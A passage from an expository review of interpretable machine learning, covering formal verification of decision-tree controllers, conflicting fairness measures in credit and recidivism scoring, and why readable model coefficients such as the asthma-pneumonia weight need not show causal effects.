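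4. Add these records to the data and fit a new tree.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and keep the tree that does best.

Most states in a game hardly matter, so VIPER doesn't treat all records equally. Before fitting each tree, it samples states in proportion to

$$V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward if the network takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then plays as usual, and $V(s)$ is the expected reward if it plays as usual throughout. The difference between $V(s)$ and the lowest $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward lost by taking the worst possible action. In the video game Pong, in which players hit a ball with movable paddles, this difference is close to zero while the ball is far away and large just before the ball passes the paddle. The tree can therefore devote its questions to the moments that decide the game. VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score in Atari's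 version of Pong, while imitation without this weighting needed 7,967.

### What VIPER's trees could prove

For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues proved only robustness. They picked five random states and calculated how far the measurements could be off before the tree chose a different action. Each calculation took less than 3 seconds. For a neural network trained on the same game, Reluplex, then a leading verifier for such networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. The proofs show that measurement errors within the calculated range don't change the tree's action, but they don't show that the action is good. They couldn't prove that the tree wins, because they had no equations for how the game moves from one state to the next.

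They therefore wrote a simpler Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent and the ball bounces without friction. The specification is that the paddle, at the bottom of the screen, never misses the ball. A game can go on forever, so no program can check it step by step to the end. The proof instead shows that if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument applies after each return, so the paddle never misses.

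Within each leaf of the tree, and between one bounce and the next, the new state is a linear function of the old one, so Bastani and colleagues could write the whole 40-step game as a logical formula made of linear inequalities. They then used Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy such formulas, to look for a starting position from which the ball fails to return.

Z3 found that the paddle can swing back and forth and miss the ball when the ball starts near the edge of the screen. The tree had only 31 nodes, but its small size hadn't exposed the fault, and neither had tests, in which it played perfectly. The original neural network didn't fail from that position, although Bastani and colleagues note that it may fail from others.

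The tree's readable structure helped the researchers repair it. They examined the counterexample, found a region of states where the tree took a clearly poor action, and added one question at the top of the tree to choose a safer action there. Making the paddle one unit longer was an alternative fix. After either change, Z3 proved within 5 seconds that the controller never loses. A neural network has no comparable place to add a rule that changes its behaviour in one region and is certain to leave everything else the same.

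The last set of proofs concerns cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole on it upright. A tree with a single question earned a perfect reward. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that, under a simplified, linear version of the physics, the pole stays up for the first ten steps.

Bastani and colleagues also wanted to prove stability, meaning that the cart and pole settle at the balance point when they start close enough to it. They found that neither the tree nor the neural network was stable. The reward required only that the pole not fall, so a controller could let it sway forever and still earn the maximum reward. They had to train another tree to imitate a classical control method that calculates its actions from the equations of motion. The new tree again has one question, and each of its two leaves holds a linear formula for how hard to push.

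The stability proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that is zero at the balance point, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the system moves. If such a function exists, the system must settle at the balance point. An optimisation program found one in 3.9 seconds. The region where stability is proven includes every state in which the position, the angle and both speeds are within 0.03 of zero.

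This proof replaces the physics with a polynomial approximation and covers only the leaf that contains the balance point, so it is in effect a proof about one linear formula. Bastani and colleagues' general argument also has a gap. It uses all states that lie both in that leaf and in the region where the leaf's formula is stable, but a system could start in such a state and cross into the other leaf before it settles. A complete proof needs a region inside the leaf that the system can't leave.

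### Longer proofs for tree controllers

Ten steps of cart-pole last only 0.2 seconds, since the standard simulation runs at 50 steps a second. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) extends the proofs with reachability analysis, which follows all possible starting states at once.

The verifier begins with a box that contains every starting state. It cuts the box along the tree's thresholds, so that all states in a piece lead to the same action. It then calculates where each piece can go in one step, encloses the result in a new box, and repeats. If no box touches a forbidden state within 200 steps, the controller is provably safe for those 200 steps. The set of reachable states is rarely box-shaped, so the new boxes also contain some states that the system can't reach, and the verifier may flag a safe controller as unsafe. Larger trees cut the boxes into more pieces, which can make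 the verifier run out of memory.

None of the cart-pole trees with nearly perfect reward could be verified as safe for the full 200 steps, and one was verified for only 27. König and colleagues conclude that reward is a poor guide to safety, even when it covers the whole safety rule. These results are weaker evidence for that than they appear, because the boxes include more than can actually happen, and the tree verified for 27 steps may never drop the pole. The toy Pong fault is more convincing because that search used the game's exact rules.

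VESPA also uses the failures to improve the controller. It traces each failing box back by ten steps and starts half of the new training games from there, so that the tree is trained on situations that may lead to failure. On average, this raised the number of proven steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7. Retraining without the failing boxes took ten rounds to match VESPA's result after two.

The method did better on a task in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Safety here means reaching the top within 200 steps. In 53 of 60 runs, VESPA turned a tree that had failed verification into one that provably succeeds from every starting position. Earlier proofs for this task had covered only 15 to 30 per cent of the starting positions.

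These are still toy problems. The state of cart-pole consists of only four numbers, yet the average proof covers only about two seconds. VIPER's tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and earned almost as much reward as the neural network, but Bastani and colleagues report no proof about it. A tree of that size would also be hard for a person to read.

### What the proofs take for granted

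Every proof above needs a specification, and proving the wrong one does not show that a model is safe. The cart-pole controllers were unstable because the reward did not include stability. A proof only that the pole stays up would have missed this. Doshi-Velez and Kim's argument about unstated requirements therefore applies to proofs too. A verifier can find a fault that no reader would spot, such as the swinging paddle, but only if the specification rules it out.

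Proofs about controllers also need a model of the environment. In toy Pong the model is exact because the researchers wrote the game. Bastani and colleagues think requiring a model is reasonable for robots, since engineers have equations of motion for most of them. But those equations leave things out, and a proof for a frictionless cart doesn't carry over to a cart with a worn wheel unless the model allows for friction. VESPA assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which isn't exactly true of any real machine. For a self-driving car, the model would have to include what other drivers do.

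The inputs must also be meaningful. The Atari tree receives seven numbers about the ball and the paddle, which another program extracts from the screen image. If that program misplaces the ball, the proof no longer applies. But these inputs make a rule such as "the ball must not pass the paddle" easy to state, because the ball's position is one of them. Nobody knows how to write that rule, let alone one about pedestrians, as a condition on thousands of pixels.

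If a rule for a loan or bail model concerns only the model's outputs, it can be checked without a model of the environment. For example, a program can check that no applicant loses points for a higher income by examining one curve of an additive model. A rule that no applicant gets a loan that will ruin them can't be checked from the model alone, because it depends on what happens to people after they borrow.

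### Proofs about neural networks

The comparison with Reluplex is from 2018, and verifiers for neural networks have improved since. Researchers have compared them every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. The 2025 competition had 8 teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and the 2026 competition had 11 teams (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

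The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, calculates limits on what each layer of a network can output for any input in a given range. If the final limits are too wide to settle the question, it splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. The tool handles many kinds of network, including transformers, the design behind today's language models. The competition's problems include networks for aircraft collision avoidance and large image classifiers, so formal proofs are no longer limited to simple models.

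A typical verification problem, however, covers much less than the safety of a whole system. Ladner and colleagues give the example of a single handwritten digit whose pixels may change only within a set limit. A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one and scores nothing if it runs out of time. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. It also affects concept bottleneck models and prototype networks, because a proof that starts from the image has to go through the deep network inside them.

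Rounding causes a further difficulty. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but computers round every result, and the last digits can depend on the software and the order of the operations. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a tiny margin, so one tool could prove that a network had no fault while another showed a fault in the same network, and both could count as correct. The organisers tightened the rules in 2026, but they acknowledge that results in borderline cases can still depend on how the computer runs the network. A single decision tree mostly avoids this problem because it compares each input with a threshold and does no arithmetic. Ensembles that add up scores face it, and so does any proof that simulates physics.

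Organisations can also make a system safer without proving anything about the controller. König and colleagues mention shielding, in which a separate program enforces the safety rule while the controller runs, for instance by blocking a dangerous action. The controller can then remain a black box, but the shield needs the same specification as a proof, and much the same model of the environment, to predict which actions are dangerous.

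## Can unfairness be seen by reading the model?

A verifier needs an exact rule to check, and people disagree about how to define fairness. Some want a model to ignore protected attributes such as sex, race or nationality. Others want its mistakes to fall equally on men and women, or on citizens and foreigners. Someone reading a model can often tell whether it uses a protected attribute, but not whether its mistakes fall equally on two groups, because that also depends on the population, as with the Florida rule list.

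### The same rule with different error rates

A hypothetical bank flags every borrower who has missed a payment as likely to default. The rule is easy to read and does not use a borrower's group. The bank then follows 1,000 borrowers from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who default | 100 | 200 |
| Defaulters whom the rule flags | 80 | 160 |
| Other borrowers whom the rule flags | 90 | 200 |

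In group A, 900 borrowers repay their loans and the rule flags 90 of them, a false positive rate of 10 per cent. In group B, 800 repay and the rule flags 200, or 25 per cent. A reliable borrower in group B is therefore two and a half times as likely to be flagged, because more of the reliable borrowers in that group have missed a payment at some point. Nobody could learn that by reading the rule. Amsterdam likewise had to test its readable welfare model on real applications to find out whom it wrongly flagged.

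Researchers measure equal treatment in many ways. *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) defines five measures that compare groups. In the table, $\hat{Y}=1$ means that the model flags a person, $Y=1$ means that the person defaults, and $G$ is the person's group.

| Measure | What must be equal for all groups | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G)$, the share of people flagged | 17% | 36% |
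| Conditional statistical parity | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G, L)$, the share flagged among people with the same legitimate features $L$ | 100% with a missed payment, 0% without | 100% with a missed payment, 0% without |
| Predictive equality | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G, Y=0)$, the false positive rate | 10% | 25% |
| Equal opportunity | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G, Y=1)$, the share of defaulters flagged | 80% | 80% |
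| Equalised odds | both the false positive rate and the share of defaulters flagged | 10% and 80% | 25% and 80% |

The bank's rule satisfies equal opportunity but fails three of the other measures, so the bank and its critics could both cite accurate results. The rule passes conditional statistical parity only because the table counts missed payments as a legitimate feature. Any model that ignores group membership and always gives the same answer to the same inputs will pass that test if $L$ contains every feature it uses. A reader can confirm this without data, but the main dispute is over which features are legitimate.

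### Why the measures conflict

Another common measure, predictive parity, compares the share of flagged people in each group who go on to default. The shares are nearly equal here, at 47 per cent in group A (80 out of 170) and 44 per cent in group B (160 out of 360). Suppose the bank finds a better rule that still catches 80 per cent of defaulters in both groups but has a false positive rate of 10 per cent in both. This rule satisfies equalised odds, but it still flags 17 per cent of group A and 24 per cent of group B. In group B it flags 160 defaulters and only 80 others, so a flagged person there has a 67 per cent chance of defaulting, compared with 47 per cent in group A. Members of group A could therefore complain that the bank turns them away at a lower risk.

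No cleverer rule avoids this. Let $p$ be a group's base rate, meaning the share of its members who default, $t$ the share of defaulters whom the rule flags, and $f$ the false positive rate. The share of the group that the rule flags is

$$pt + (1-p)f$$

If $t$ and $f$ are the same in both groups, the shares flagged differ by $(p_B - p_A)(t - f)$. With different base rates, this is zero only if $t = f$, in which case the rule flags defaulters no more often than anybody else and is useless. The odds that a flagged person defaults are

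$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

If both groups have the same $t$ and $f$, these odds are higher in the group with the higher base rate. A useful rule can therefore satisfy both predictive parity and equalised odds only if the base rates are equal or the rule never flags a reliable borrower.

The dispute about COMPAS, the proprietary score that US courts use, was partly about this conflict between fairness measures. ProPublica complained that the false positive rate was higher for Black defendants than for white ones, and Northpointe, the score's developer, defended it with measures that included predictive parity. Someone has to decide which kind of inequality matters most, because that can't be determined from the formula or the data.

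### Race terms that anyone could see

Readable models have an advantage when the complaint is about a factor in the formula. Many clinical scores adjust for the patient's race, and Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, called on doctors to reconsider the practice. They argued that the adjustments may direct more attention or resources to white patients. If a score subtracts points for Black patients, for example, a Black patient has to be sicker than a white one to reach the same total. A US government agency's summary of the paper lists diagnostic errors and delays in care among the dangers.

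Two of the scores, one estimating kidney function and the other a woman's chance of a vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean, had already been criticized. Vyas and colleagues report that clinicians had persuaded their institutions to remove the race adjustment. The critics could find the term they objected to without patient records, and the institutions knew exactly what to remove. A neural network trained on records that include race has no single term that can be removed in this way.

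But seeing the race term did not settle whether it belonged there. Vyas and colleagues recall a 2003 debate in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. One side thought that racial categories reflected genetic differences and could be clinically useful, while the other thought the harms outweighed any small benefit. Linder (2020) notes in *Race Correction in Clinical Calculations* that most of the tools assume a genetic cause, though unequal healthcare and other confounding factors are more likely explanations. Doctors need medical evidence to decide between these views, and patient data to find out whether a score without the term makes as many mistakes about Black patients as about white patients.

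### What secrecy did to the debate about COMPAS

The same questions are harder to answer when the formula is secret, as it is for COMPAS. Its documentation describes the score as a weighted sum that changes linearly with age. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tested this description with records from Broward County. The documentation says that only a higher age and a higher age at first arrest can lower the score. People whose first arrest is the current one, and whose other answers all indicate the lowest risk, should therefore have the lowest possible scores for their age. If the documentation were right, those scores would form a straight line when plotted against age. But the line bends, falling by 0.056 points a year up to the age of 33 and by only 0.021 a year after 50.

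ProPublica assumed that COMPAS scores change with age in a straight line when it concluded that they depended on race. Black defendants in these data are younger, with a median age of 27 against 33, so a mistake about age can look like an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their own age curve from the scores and tried to predict the rest. Adding race to their best model reduced its typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

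That conclusion is less certain than it sounds. Every method they tried did slightly better with race than without it. They also lacked the answers to 22 questions about work, education and drug use that feed into the score. One of these asks how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage, which Rudin and colleagues themselves call a proxy for socioeconomic status. They admit that only the designers of COMPAS could confirm the reconstruction. Two teams have now investigated the score at length and still disagree about something the company could settle by publishing its formula.

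Secrecy also harms individual defendants. Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole after a mistake on his COMPAS form. He found the mistake but couldn't show that it had changed his score, because he didn't know how the answers were weighted. Rudin and colleagues argue that transparency is itself a kind of procedural fairness, since people should be able to check a calculation that decides their future. This seems to me the better argument for readable scores, because it holds whichever measure of group fairness one prefers.

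People can read a model's formula and still disagree about whether it is fair to different groups. The same researchers considered a very simple model that predicts an arrest within two years for anyone aged 24 or under and no arrest for everyone else. Its false positive rate was about 10 per cent higher for African-American defendants than for white ones, because more of them were young. COMPAS had a larger gap, but by ProPublica's measure the age rule is unfair too. Comparing only people of the same age would remove the gap, because the rule treats them alike. But by that standard, no policy aimed at the young could count as unfair to African-Americans, however many more of them it affected. Rudin and colleagues don't say which view is right, but they argue that people can have this debate about a rule they can see and can hardly begin it about COMPAS.

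### Proxies

A model that leaves out a protected attribute may still use proxies for it. Jo and colleagues give the example of race, which is closely linked to ZIP code and income in the United States. Leblanc (2023) points out in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* that such links may be numerous, complex and unknown. Someone reading the model can see exactly how it uses a harmless-looking feature without seeing what that feature reveals about people.

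Even the missed payment in the bank's rule is a proxy for group membership, since group B makes up half of all borrowers but 68 per cent of those with a missed payment. It is also a good reason for a lender to be cautious, because 47 per cent of group A borrowers with a missed payment default, against 2 per cent of those without one, and the contrast in group B is similar. Most people would probably accept the use of missed payments but object to a postcode that predicted default only because it predicted group membership. An auditor needs data on group membership to tell these cases apart. A short model makes this work easier, since a score with five features leaves only five to investigate.

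Using a protected attribute is not always unfair. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2023) discusses admission tests that applicants can retake if they can afford it. The same result may then mean different things for rich and poor applicants, and a model that takes wealth into account can judge both more accurately. A group term in a model is therefore a reason to investigate further. The term may also be unstable, since equally accurate additive models of recidivism data can differ in how they use race.

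### What a simple model leaves out

Simplicity can make a model less fair. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) call a model simple if it sorts people into cells by the values of some features, ignores the other features, and gives everyone in a cell the cell's average score. Small decision trees work like this. The theory assumes that people with the same features are equally qualified whatever their group, but that the advantaged group makes up a larger share of people at each higher level of qualification.

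Their example is a college that stops reading admission essays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 applicants have the same grades, 100 from an advantaged group and 100 from a disadvantaged one. In both groups, applicants with strong essays will later perform at 90 and those with weak essays at 70. Sixty advantaged applicants wrote strong essays, but only 30 disadvantaged ones did, perhaps because their schools had less money. Without the essays, the college gives all 200 the same score of 79.

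Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every simple model, some more complex model does better on both performance and equity, meaning the disadvantaged group's share of the places. If the college has 90 places and draws lots, it admits about 45 disadvantaged applicants, and the average performance is 79. If it first admits the 30 disadvantaged applicants with strong essays and then draws lots for the other 60 places, it admits about 55 disadvantaged applicants, and the average performance is about 81.

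Their second result is that leaving out information can create an incentive to use group membership. Without essays, the advantaged applicants average 82 and the disadvantaged ones 76, so a college that cares only about performance would gain by preferring the advantaged group. If it also considered essays, it would gain nothing from knowing an applicant's group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the laws came in, possibly because employers used race to guess whether applicants had a record.

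The first result shows that some more complex model is fairer, but it doesn't show that making a model more complex makes it fairer. The better model in the example treats the two groups differently, which the law may forbid. If the college instead read everyone's essay and admitted the 90 best applicants, only 30 of those admitted would be disadvantaged, fewer than under the lottery. The result doesn't cover additive models or point scores, which don't sort people into cells of this kind, and black boxes can lack important features too. It also doesn't undermine the claim that simple models are easier to check, since a reader could see at once that the college's rule ignores essays.

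### Building fairness into a tree

Developers can also choose a group measure and enforce it while they train the model. Jo and colleagues did this for decision trees up to three questions deep. Their program, FairOCT, searches for the most accurate tree that keeps the gap between groups below a limit $\delta$. Yes-or-no variables record which feature each node tests, which answer each leaf gives and where each training case ends up. The share of each group that the tree flags is a sum of these variables divided by the group's size, so the limit on the gap becomes a linear constraint that standard optimisation software can handle.

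Tests of FairOCT used data about reoffending, income and credit, and compared its trees with larger models that other fairness methods had adjusted. At the same gap between groups, the best complex models were on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate than the trees. The trees had at most 15 nodes, compared with about 59,000 in a random forest, for example. FairOCT regularly found trees with almost no gap, while the other methods rarely got the gap that low. By Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem, a better complex model exists, but developers still have to find it.

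A tree that gives everybody the same answer has no gap between groups, so near-perfect parity is not much of an achievement by itself. On the reoffending data, the FairOCT trees were 55 to 68 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for tossing a coin. The limit on the gap also applies only to the training data, so the gap may be wider among new people. For three-question trees, the program often used up its three hours before it could prove that it had found the best tree.

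A reader couldn't tell the fair tree from ordinary ones by reading it. Its fairness depends on how its questions divide the two groups, and the developers could enforce that only because they knew the group and outcome of every training case.

### Claims about explanations

Many researchers nevertheless write as though explaining a model makes it fair. Deck and colleagues collected 175 articles on explainable AI and fairness and sorted their claims into seven types, including claims that explanations help report unfairness, reduce it, or make decisions feel fairer to people. They found that the claims were often vague, lacked a position on what fairness requires, or exaggerated what the methods could do. Some articles, for instance, wrongly treated a low importance for race or sex as a guarantee of statistical parity, even though other features can act as proxies for these attributes. When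 base rates differ between groups, a model may even have to use the protected attribute to achieve parity.

The survey covers mostly post-hoc methods, and Deck and colleagues, like Rudin, view interpretable models more favorably. But even a readable rule list addresses only a small part of procedural fairness. Deck and colleagues cite the psychologist Gerald Leventhal's six components, which include consistency, accuracy and the chance to correct a decision. A rule list applies its rules consistently, but a defendant can have a wrong decision corrected only if somebody hears the appeal.

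Despite the criticism, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) still lists fairness among the benefits of explanations, on the grounds that they can uncover bias and "thus, ensure" fair decisions. But uncovering a bias doesn't remove it, and a model may still be biased when an explanation reveals no bias.

More recent work examines whether the explanations themselves are fair. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* argues that earlier surveys missed this question because researchers assumed that fair predictions or good explanations would make the explanations fair. A post-hoc explanation may be less accurate for one group than for another. A readable model avoids that problem, because everyone gets the same formula, but it can still leave one group with worse recourse, meaning the changes that would turn a refusal into an approval.

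The loan score from earlier, which approves anyone with at least 6 points, shows how. An applicant with a steady job who lives in the right postcode area has 5 points and needs only some savings. An applicant with no points needs both a steady job and a clean payment record. If most refused applicants in one group resemble the first and most in the other resemble the second, those in the second group have to change much more to get a loan, even if the score has the same error rates for both groups. A program can work out the smallest change each applicant needs from the score alone, but the bank has to know who belongs to which group before it can compare the groups.

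## Does an interpretable model show what causes what?

A refused applicant with 5 points on the loan score can get the loan by building up some savings, but that may not make her more likely to repay. Savers may repay more often for some other reason, such as higher incomes. Causality in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense requires the real outcome to change along with the prediction. A reader can work out the change in the prediction from an interpretable model alone, but has to know how the data came about to predict the change in the outcome.

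### Why a curve shows only association

A program fits a model by finding the curves that best match the recorded outcomes. The records show which values occur together but not why, so an equation can be short and accurate but have cause and effect reversed. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, imagine students whose grades rise with every hour they study. A teacher who knows only the grades could use a fitted line to estimate hours of study, and the estimates may be accurate. But giving a student extra points wouldn't change how long the student had studied.

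A confounder can also mislead a reader. *Causality Learning* (Xu, Duong and colleagues, 2020) defines a confounder as a variable that affects both the treatment and the outcome. Old age could be one in Lipton's flu example, where the weight on vaccination can change sign once the model includes age. Adding age removes this distortion, but only if the data include it, and there may be other confounders that nobody recorded.

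### How asthma came to look protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the pneumonia case that Lipton recounts. In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions tried to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one dataset, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor.) A less accurate program that produced readable rules learned the strange rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

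In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract for the science association AAAS, Caruana recalls that the team asked its doctors about the pattern and they thought it was probably real. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, so hospitals had probably admitted most patients with asthma immediately, some perhaps directly to intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. The 2015 paper presents the intensive-care explanation as fact, but the patient features it lists don't include intensive care. The explanation is therefore based on what the doctors knew about hospital practice.

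The team rejected the neural networks and chose logistic regression. That model also gave asthma a negative weight, but the researchers could simply change it. They could have repaired the networks too, for example by retraining them without asthma patients, but they worried that they didn't know what else needed repair. If pregnant women with pneumonia had also received aggressive treatment, a network might have rated them as low-risk, and a hospital might have sent them home.

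Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, about 11 per cent of whom had died. They fitted an additive model with a curve for each of the 46 features and 10 heat maps for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than that of a random forest (0.846) or logistic regression (0.843). Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. The researchers say this could be repaired by removing the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Every term in their model averages zero over the training patients, so removing one doesn't shift the predictions up or down overall.

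Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. The team in the 1990s hadn't noticed these patterns, although it had readable models too. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, and they recommend investigating further before anyone edits the model's terms.

Some of the model's other patterns make sense for predicting risk but not for deciding care. Patients who hadn't had a blood urea nitrogen test had a lower predicted risk, presumably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. Skipping the test for a sick patient would lower her predicted risk without making her safer. A second model in the same paper predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. High doses of chemotherapy drugs raise the predicted risk, probably because they indicate a cancer that isn't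 responding well, so the pattern doesn't show that withholding the drugs would keep a patient out of hospital.

### The same model for an insurer and a doctor

This example uses invented numbers to show how far such a coefficient can mislead. Suppose a hospital sends all its pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care and gives the other pneumonia patients ordinary care.

| Patients | Death rate | Log-odds | Difference from patients without asthma |
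|---|---|---|---|
| Without asthma, ordinary care | 10% | −2.20 | 0 |
| With asthma, intensive care | 5% | −2.94 | −0.75 |
| With asthma, ordinary care (never happens) | 15% | −1.73 | +0.46 |

A logistic regression with asthma as its only feature has a coefficient of about −0.75. That coefficient is correct for an insurer who wants to know how many patients will die under current practice. But if the invented hospital used the model to decide who needs no special care, 150 of every 1,000 asthma patients would die instead of 50. Caruana (2022) likewise says the real model is good for health insurance but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

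The model could pass any test on held-out patients from the same hospital, because those patients received the same treatment as the patients it was trained on. Correcting the coefficient to +0.46 would make the model less accurate on such a test. People noticed the fault in the 1990s only because they could read the rule and it contradicted what they already knew about asthma.

Experts find faults this way only if something in the model surprises them. If intensive care had reduced the death rate among asthma patients only to 12 per cent, the coefficient for asthma would be about +0.2. A doctor would expect asthma to raise the risk and so would probably see nothing wrong, but the model would still greatly underestimate the danger to asthma patients given only ordinary care. Experts also have to look at the right curve. The model for hospital readmissions has more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana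 and colleagues acknowledge that experts can't carefully examine that many.

It is easy to edit the model but hard to choose the new value. Removing the asthma term gives asthma patients a predicted risk of about 10 per cent, which is still too low. The correct value depends on the 15 per cent in the bottom row, which a doctor has to estimate because the hospital never gives asthma patients ordinary care and so has no data on it. Deleting asthma from the data and refitting the model could bring the problem back, because a related feature such as wheezing could pick up part of the same pattern.

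The −0.75 can be correct as the total effect of asthma, which includes everything that asthma brings about. In this hospital, asthma leads to intensive care, which prevents enough deaths to lower the overall risk. If everyone received ordinary care, asthma would raise the risk of death, and this is its direct effect. A hospital deciding on treatment needs the direct effect, because its decision may take away the intensive care.

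### The Table 2 fallacy

Medical papers often have a second table that lists a coefficient for every variable in a model. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, warn against interpreting all these coefficients in the same way. Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke, with the model

$$\text{log-odds of stroke} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{HIV} + \beta_2\,\text{smoking} + \beta_3\,\text{age}$$

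They assume that age affects smoking, that age and smoking both affect the chance of HIV infection, and that all three affect the risk of stroke. Because the model includes smoking and age, $\beta_1$ gives the total effect of HIV. But $\beta_2$ doesn't give the total effect of smoking, because it compares people with the same HIV status and so leaves out any strokes that smoking causes by making infection more likely. The age coefficient, $\beta_3$, leaves out every effect of age that works through smoking or HIV. A health ministry that used $\beta_2$ to predict how many strokes an anti-smoking campaign would prevent could therefore get the wrong number, even if the model is correct.

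Now suppose an unmeasured factor, such as stress, affects both smoking and stroke. The HIV coefficient is still correct, because stress is connected with HIV only through smoking, which the model includes. But the smoking coefficient combines the effects of smoking and stress.

The age coefficient is also biased, though less obviously. If age and stress both make people more likely to smoke, a young smoker is more likely to be stressed than an old one, so comparing young and old smokers also compares more and less stressed people. The researchers can't fix this by dropping smoking from the model, because they need it to estimate the effect of HIV. Westreich and Greenland recommend fitting a separate model for each total effect, with the variables needed to estimate it.

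An additive model with 46 curves is much like a Table 2 with 46 rows. All the curves look alike, so a reader may assume that they all have causal meaning, and of the same kind. Caruana and colleagues say their models are so easy to read that it is tempting to interpret them causally. They warn that adding or removing a feature and refitting the model would change some of the other curves.

### The same causal reading for a black box

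Under the right conditions, a curve does show a causal effect, but the conditions are the same for a black box. Researchers often summarise a black box $g$ with a partial dependence plot. To find the height of the plot where a feature $X$ has the value $x$, a program sets $X$ to $x$ for all $n$ cases in the data. It leaves each case's other features, $c_i$, as they are, and averages the predictions:

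$$\bar g(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(x, c_i)$$

Zhao and Hastie point out that this matches the back-door adjustment, Judea Pearl's formula for the average outcome if somebody set $X$ to $x$:

$$E[Y \mid do(X=x)] = \sum_c E[Y \mid X=x, C=c]\,P(C=c)$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, $C$ stands for the other features, and $do(X=x)$ means that somebody sets $X$ to $x$ rather than just observing it. The plot shows the causal effect if $g$ accurately predicts the average outcome and $C$ meets the back-door criterion. $C$ meets this criterion if no feature in $C$ is an effect of $X$ and the features in $C$ block every back-door path, which roughly means that they account for every common cause of $X$ and $Y$.

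For an additive model, the partial dependence plot for a feature is the model's own curve for that feature, shifted by a constant. (If the model predicts a probability, this holds for the log-odds.) The model's curve for age therefore has a causal meaning under the same conditions as a partial dependence plot from a random forest. A readable model saves computing the plot, but somebody still has to check those conditions.

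Zhao and Hastie tried the method with three black-box algorithms on house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assumed that air pollution doesn't affect the other recorded features, such as crime and the age of the houses, and that these features block all the back-door paths. The plots suggest that pollution hardly affects prices until it reaches a certain level, where prices drop. Zhao and Hastie don't claim that pollution causes the drop, since an unrecorded confounder could also produce it, and they describe their assumptions as subjective judgements.

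In data on 398 car models, the country of origin affects most of the other features, so a plot that holds those features fixed shows only the direct effect of origin on fuel economy. Japanese cars travelled much further on a gallon than American ones, but American engines were more than twice as large. The difference in fuel economy was much smaller with engine size and the other features held fixed. Which difference to use depends on the question. A manufacturer that wants to know whether Japanese engineering saves fuel needs the smaller one, while a government that wants to predict the effect of importing more Japanese cars needs the larger.

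The choice of algorithm can also change the result. On the same cars, the three black boxes gave conflicting results on whether slower acceleration goes with higher or lower fuel efficiency when the other features are held fixed. Readable models have this problem too, since equally accurate ones can have different curves.

### Curves that show what doctors do

A model's curve sometimes mainly reflects the actions of the people who produced the data. *Neural Additive Models* (2020) presents a model of deaths in intensive care in which the risk is lowest at a systolic blood pressure near 120 and rises on either side. But as blood pressure increases, the risk also drops a little at 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors start stronger treatments at these values, according to the paper. Raising a patient's blood pressure from 199 to 201 would lower the predicted risk, but any benefit to the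 patient would come from the treatment. The same model predicts a lower risk of death in intensive care for patients with AIDS, but this doesn't show that AIDS protects them.

Lengerich, Caruana, Nunnally and colleagues studied such patterns in a 2025 article, which *Hidden Risk from Round Numbers in Clinical Decisions* summarises. They fitted readable models of mortality to four datasets and found two kinds of distortion. The risk changes abruptly at round numbers where doctors change the treatment. Elsewhere, sicker patients receive so much more treatment that a dangerous condition appears harmless or even protective, as asthma did. The researchers suggest using the models to improve medical practice. For example, if the risk falls just above a threshold because treatment starts there, some patients just below it might also benefit from treatment.

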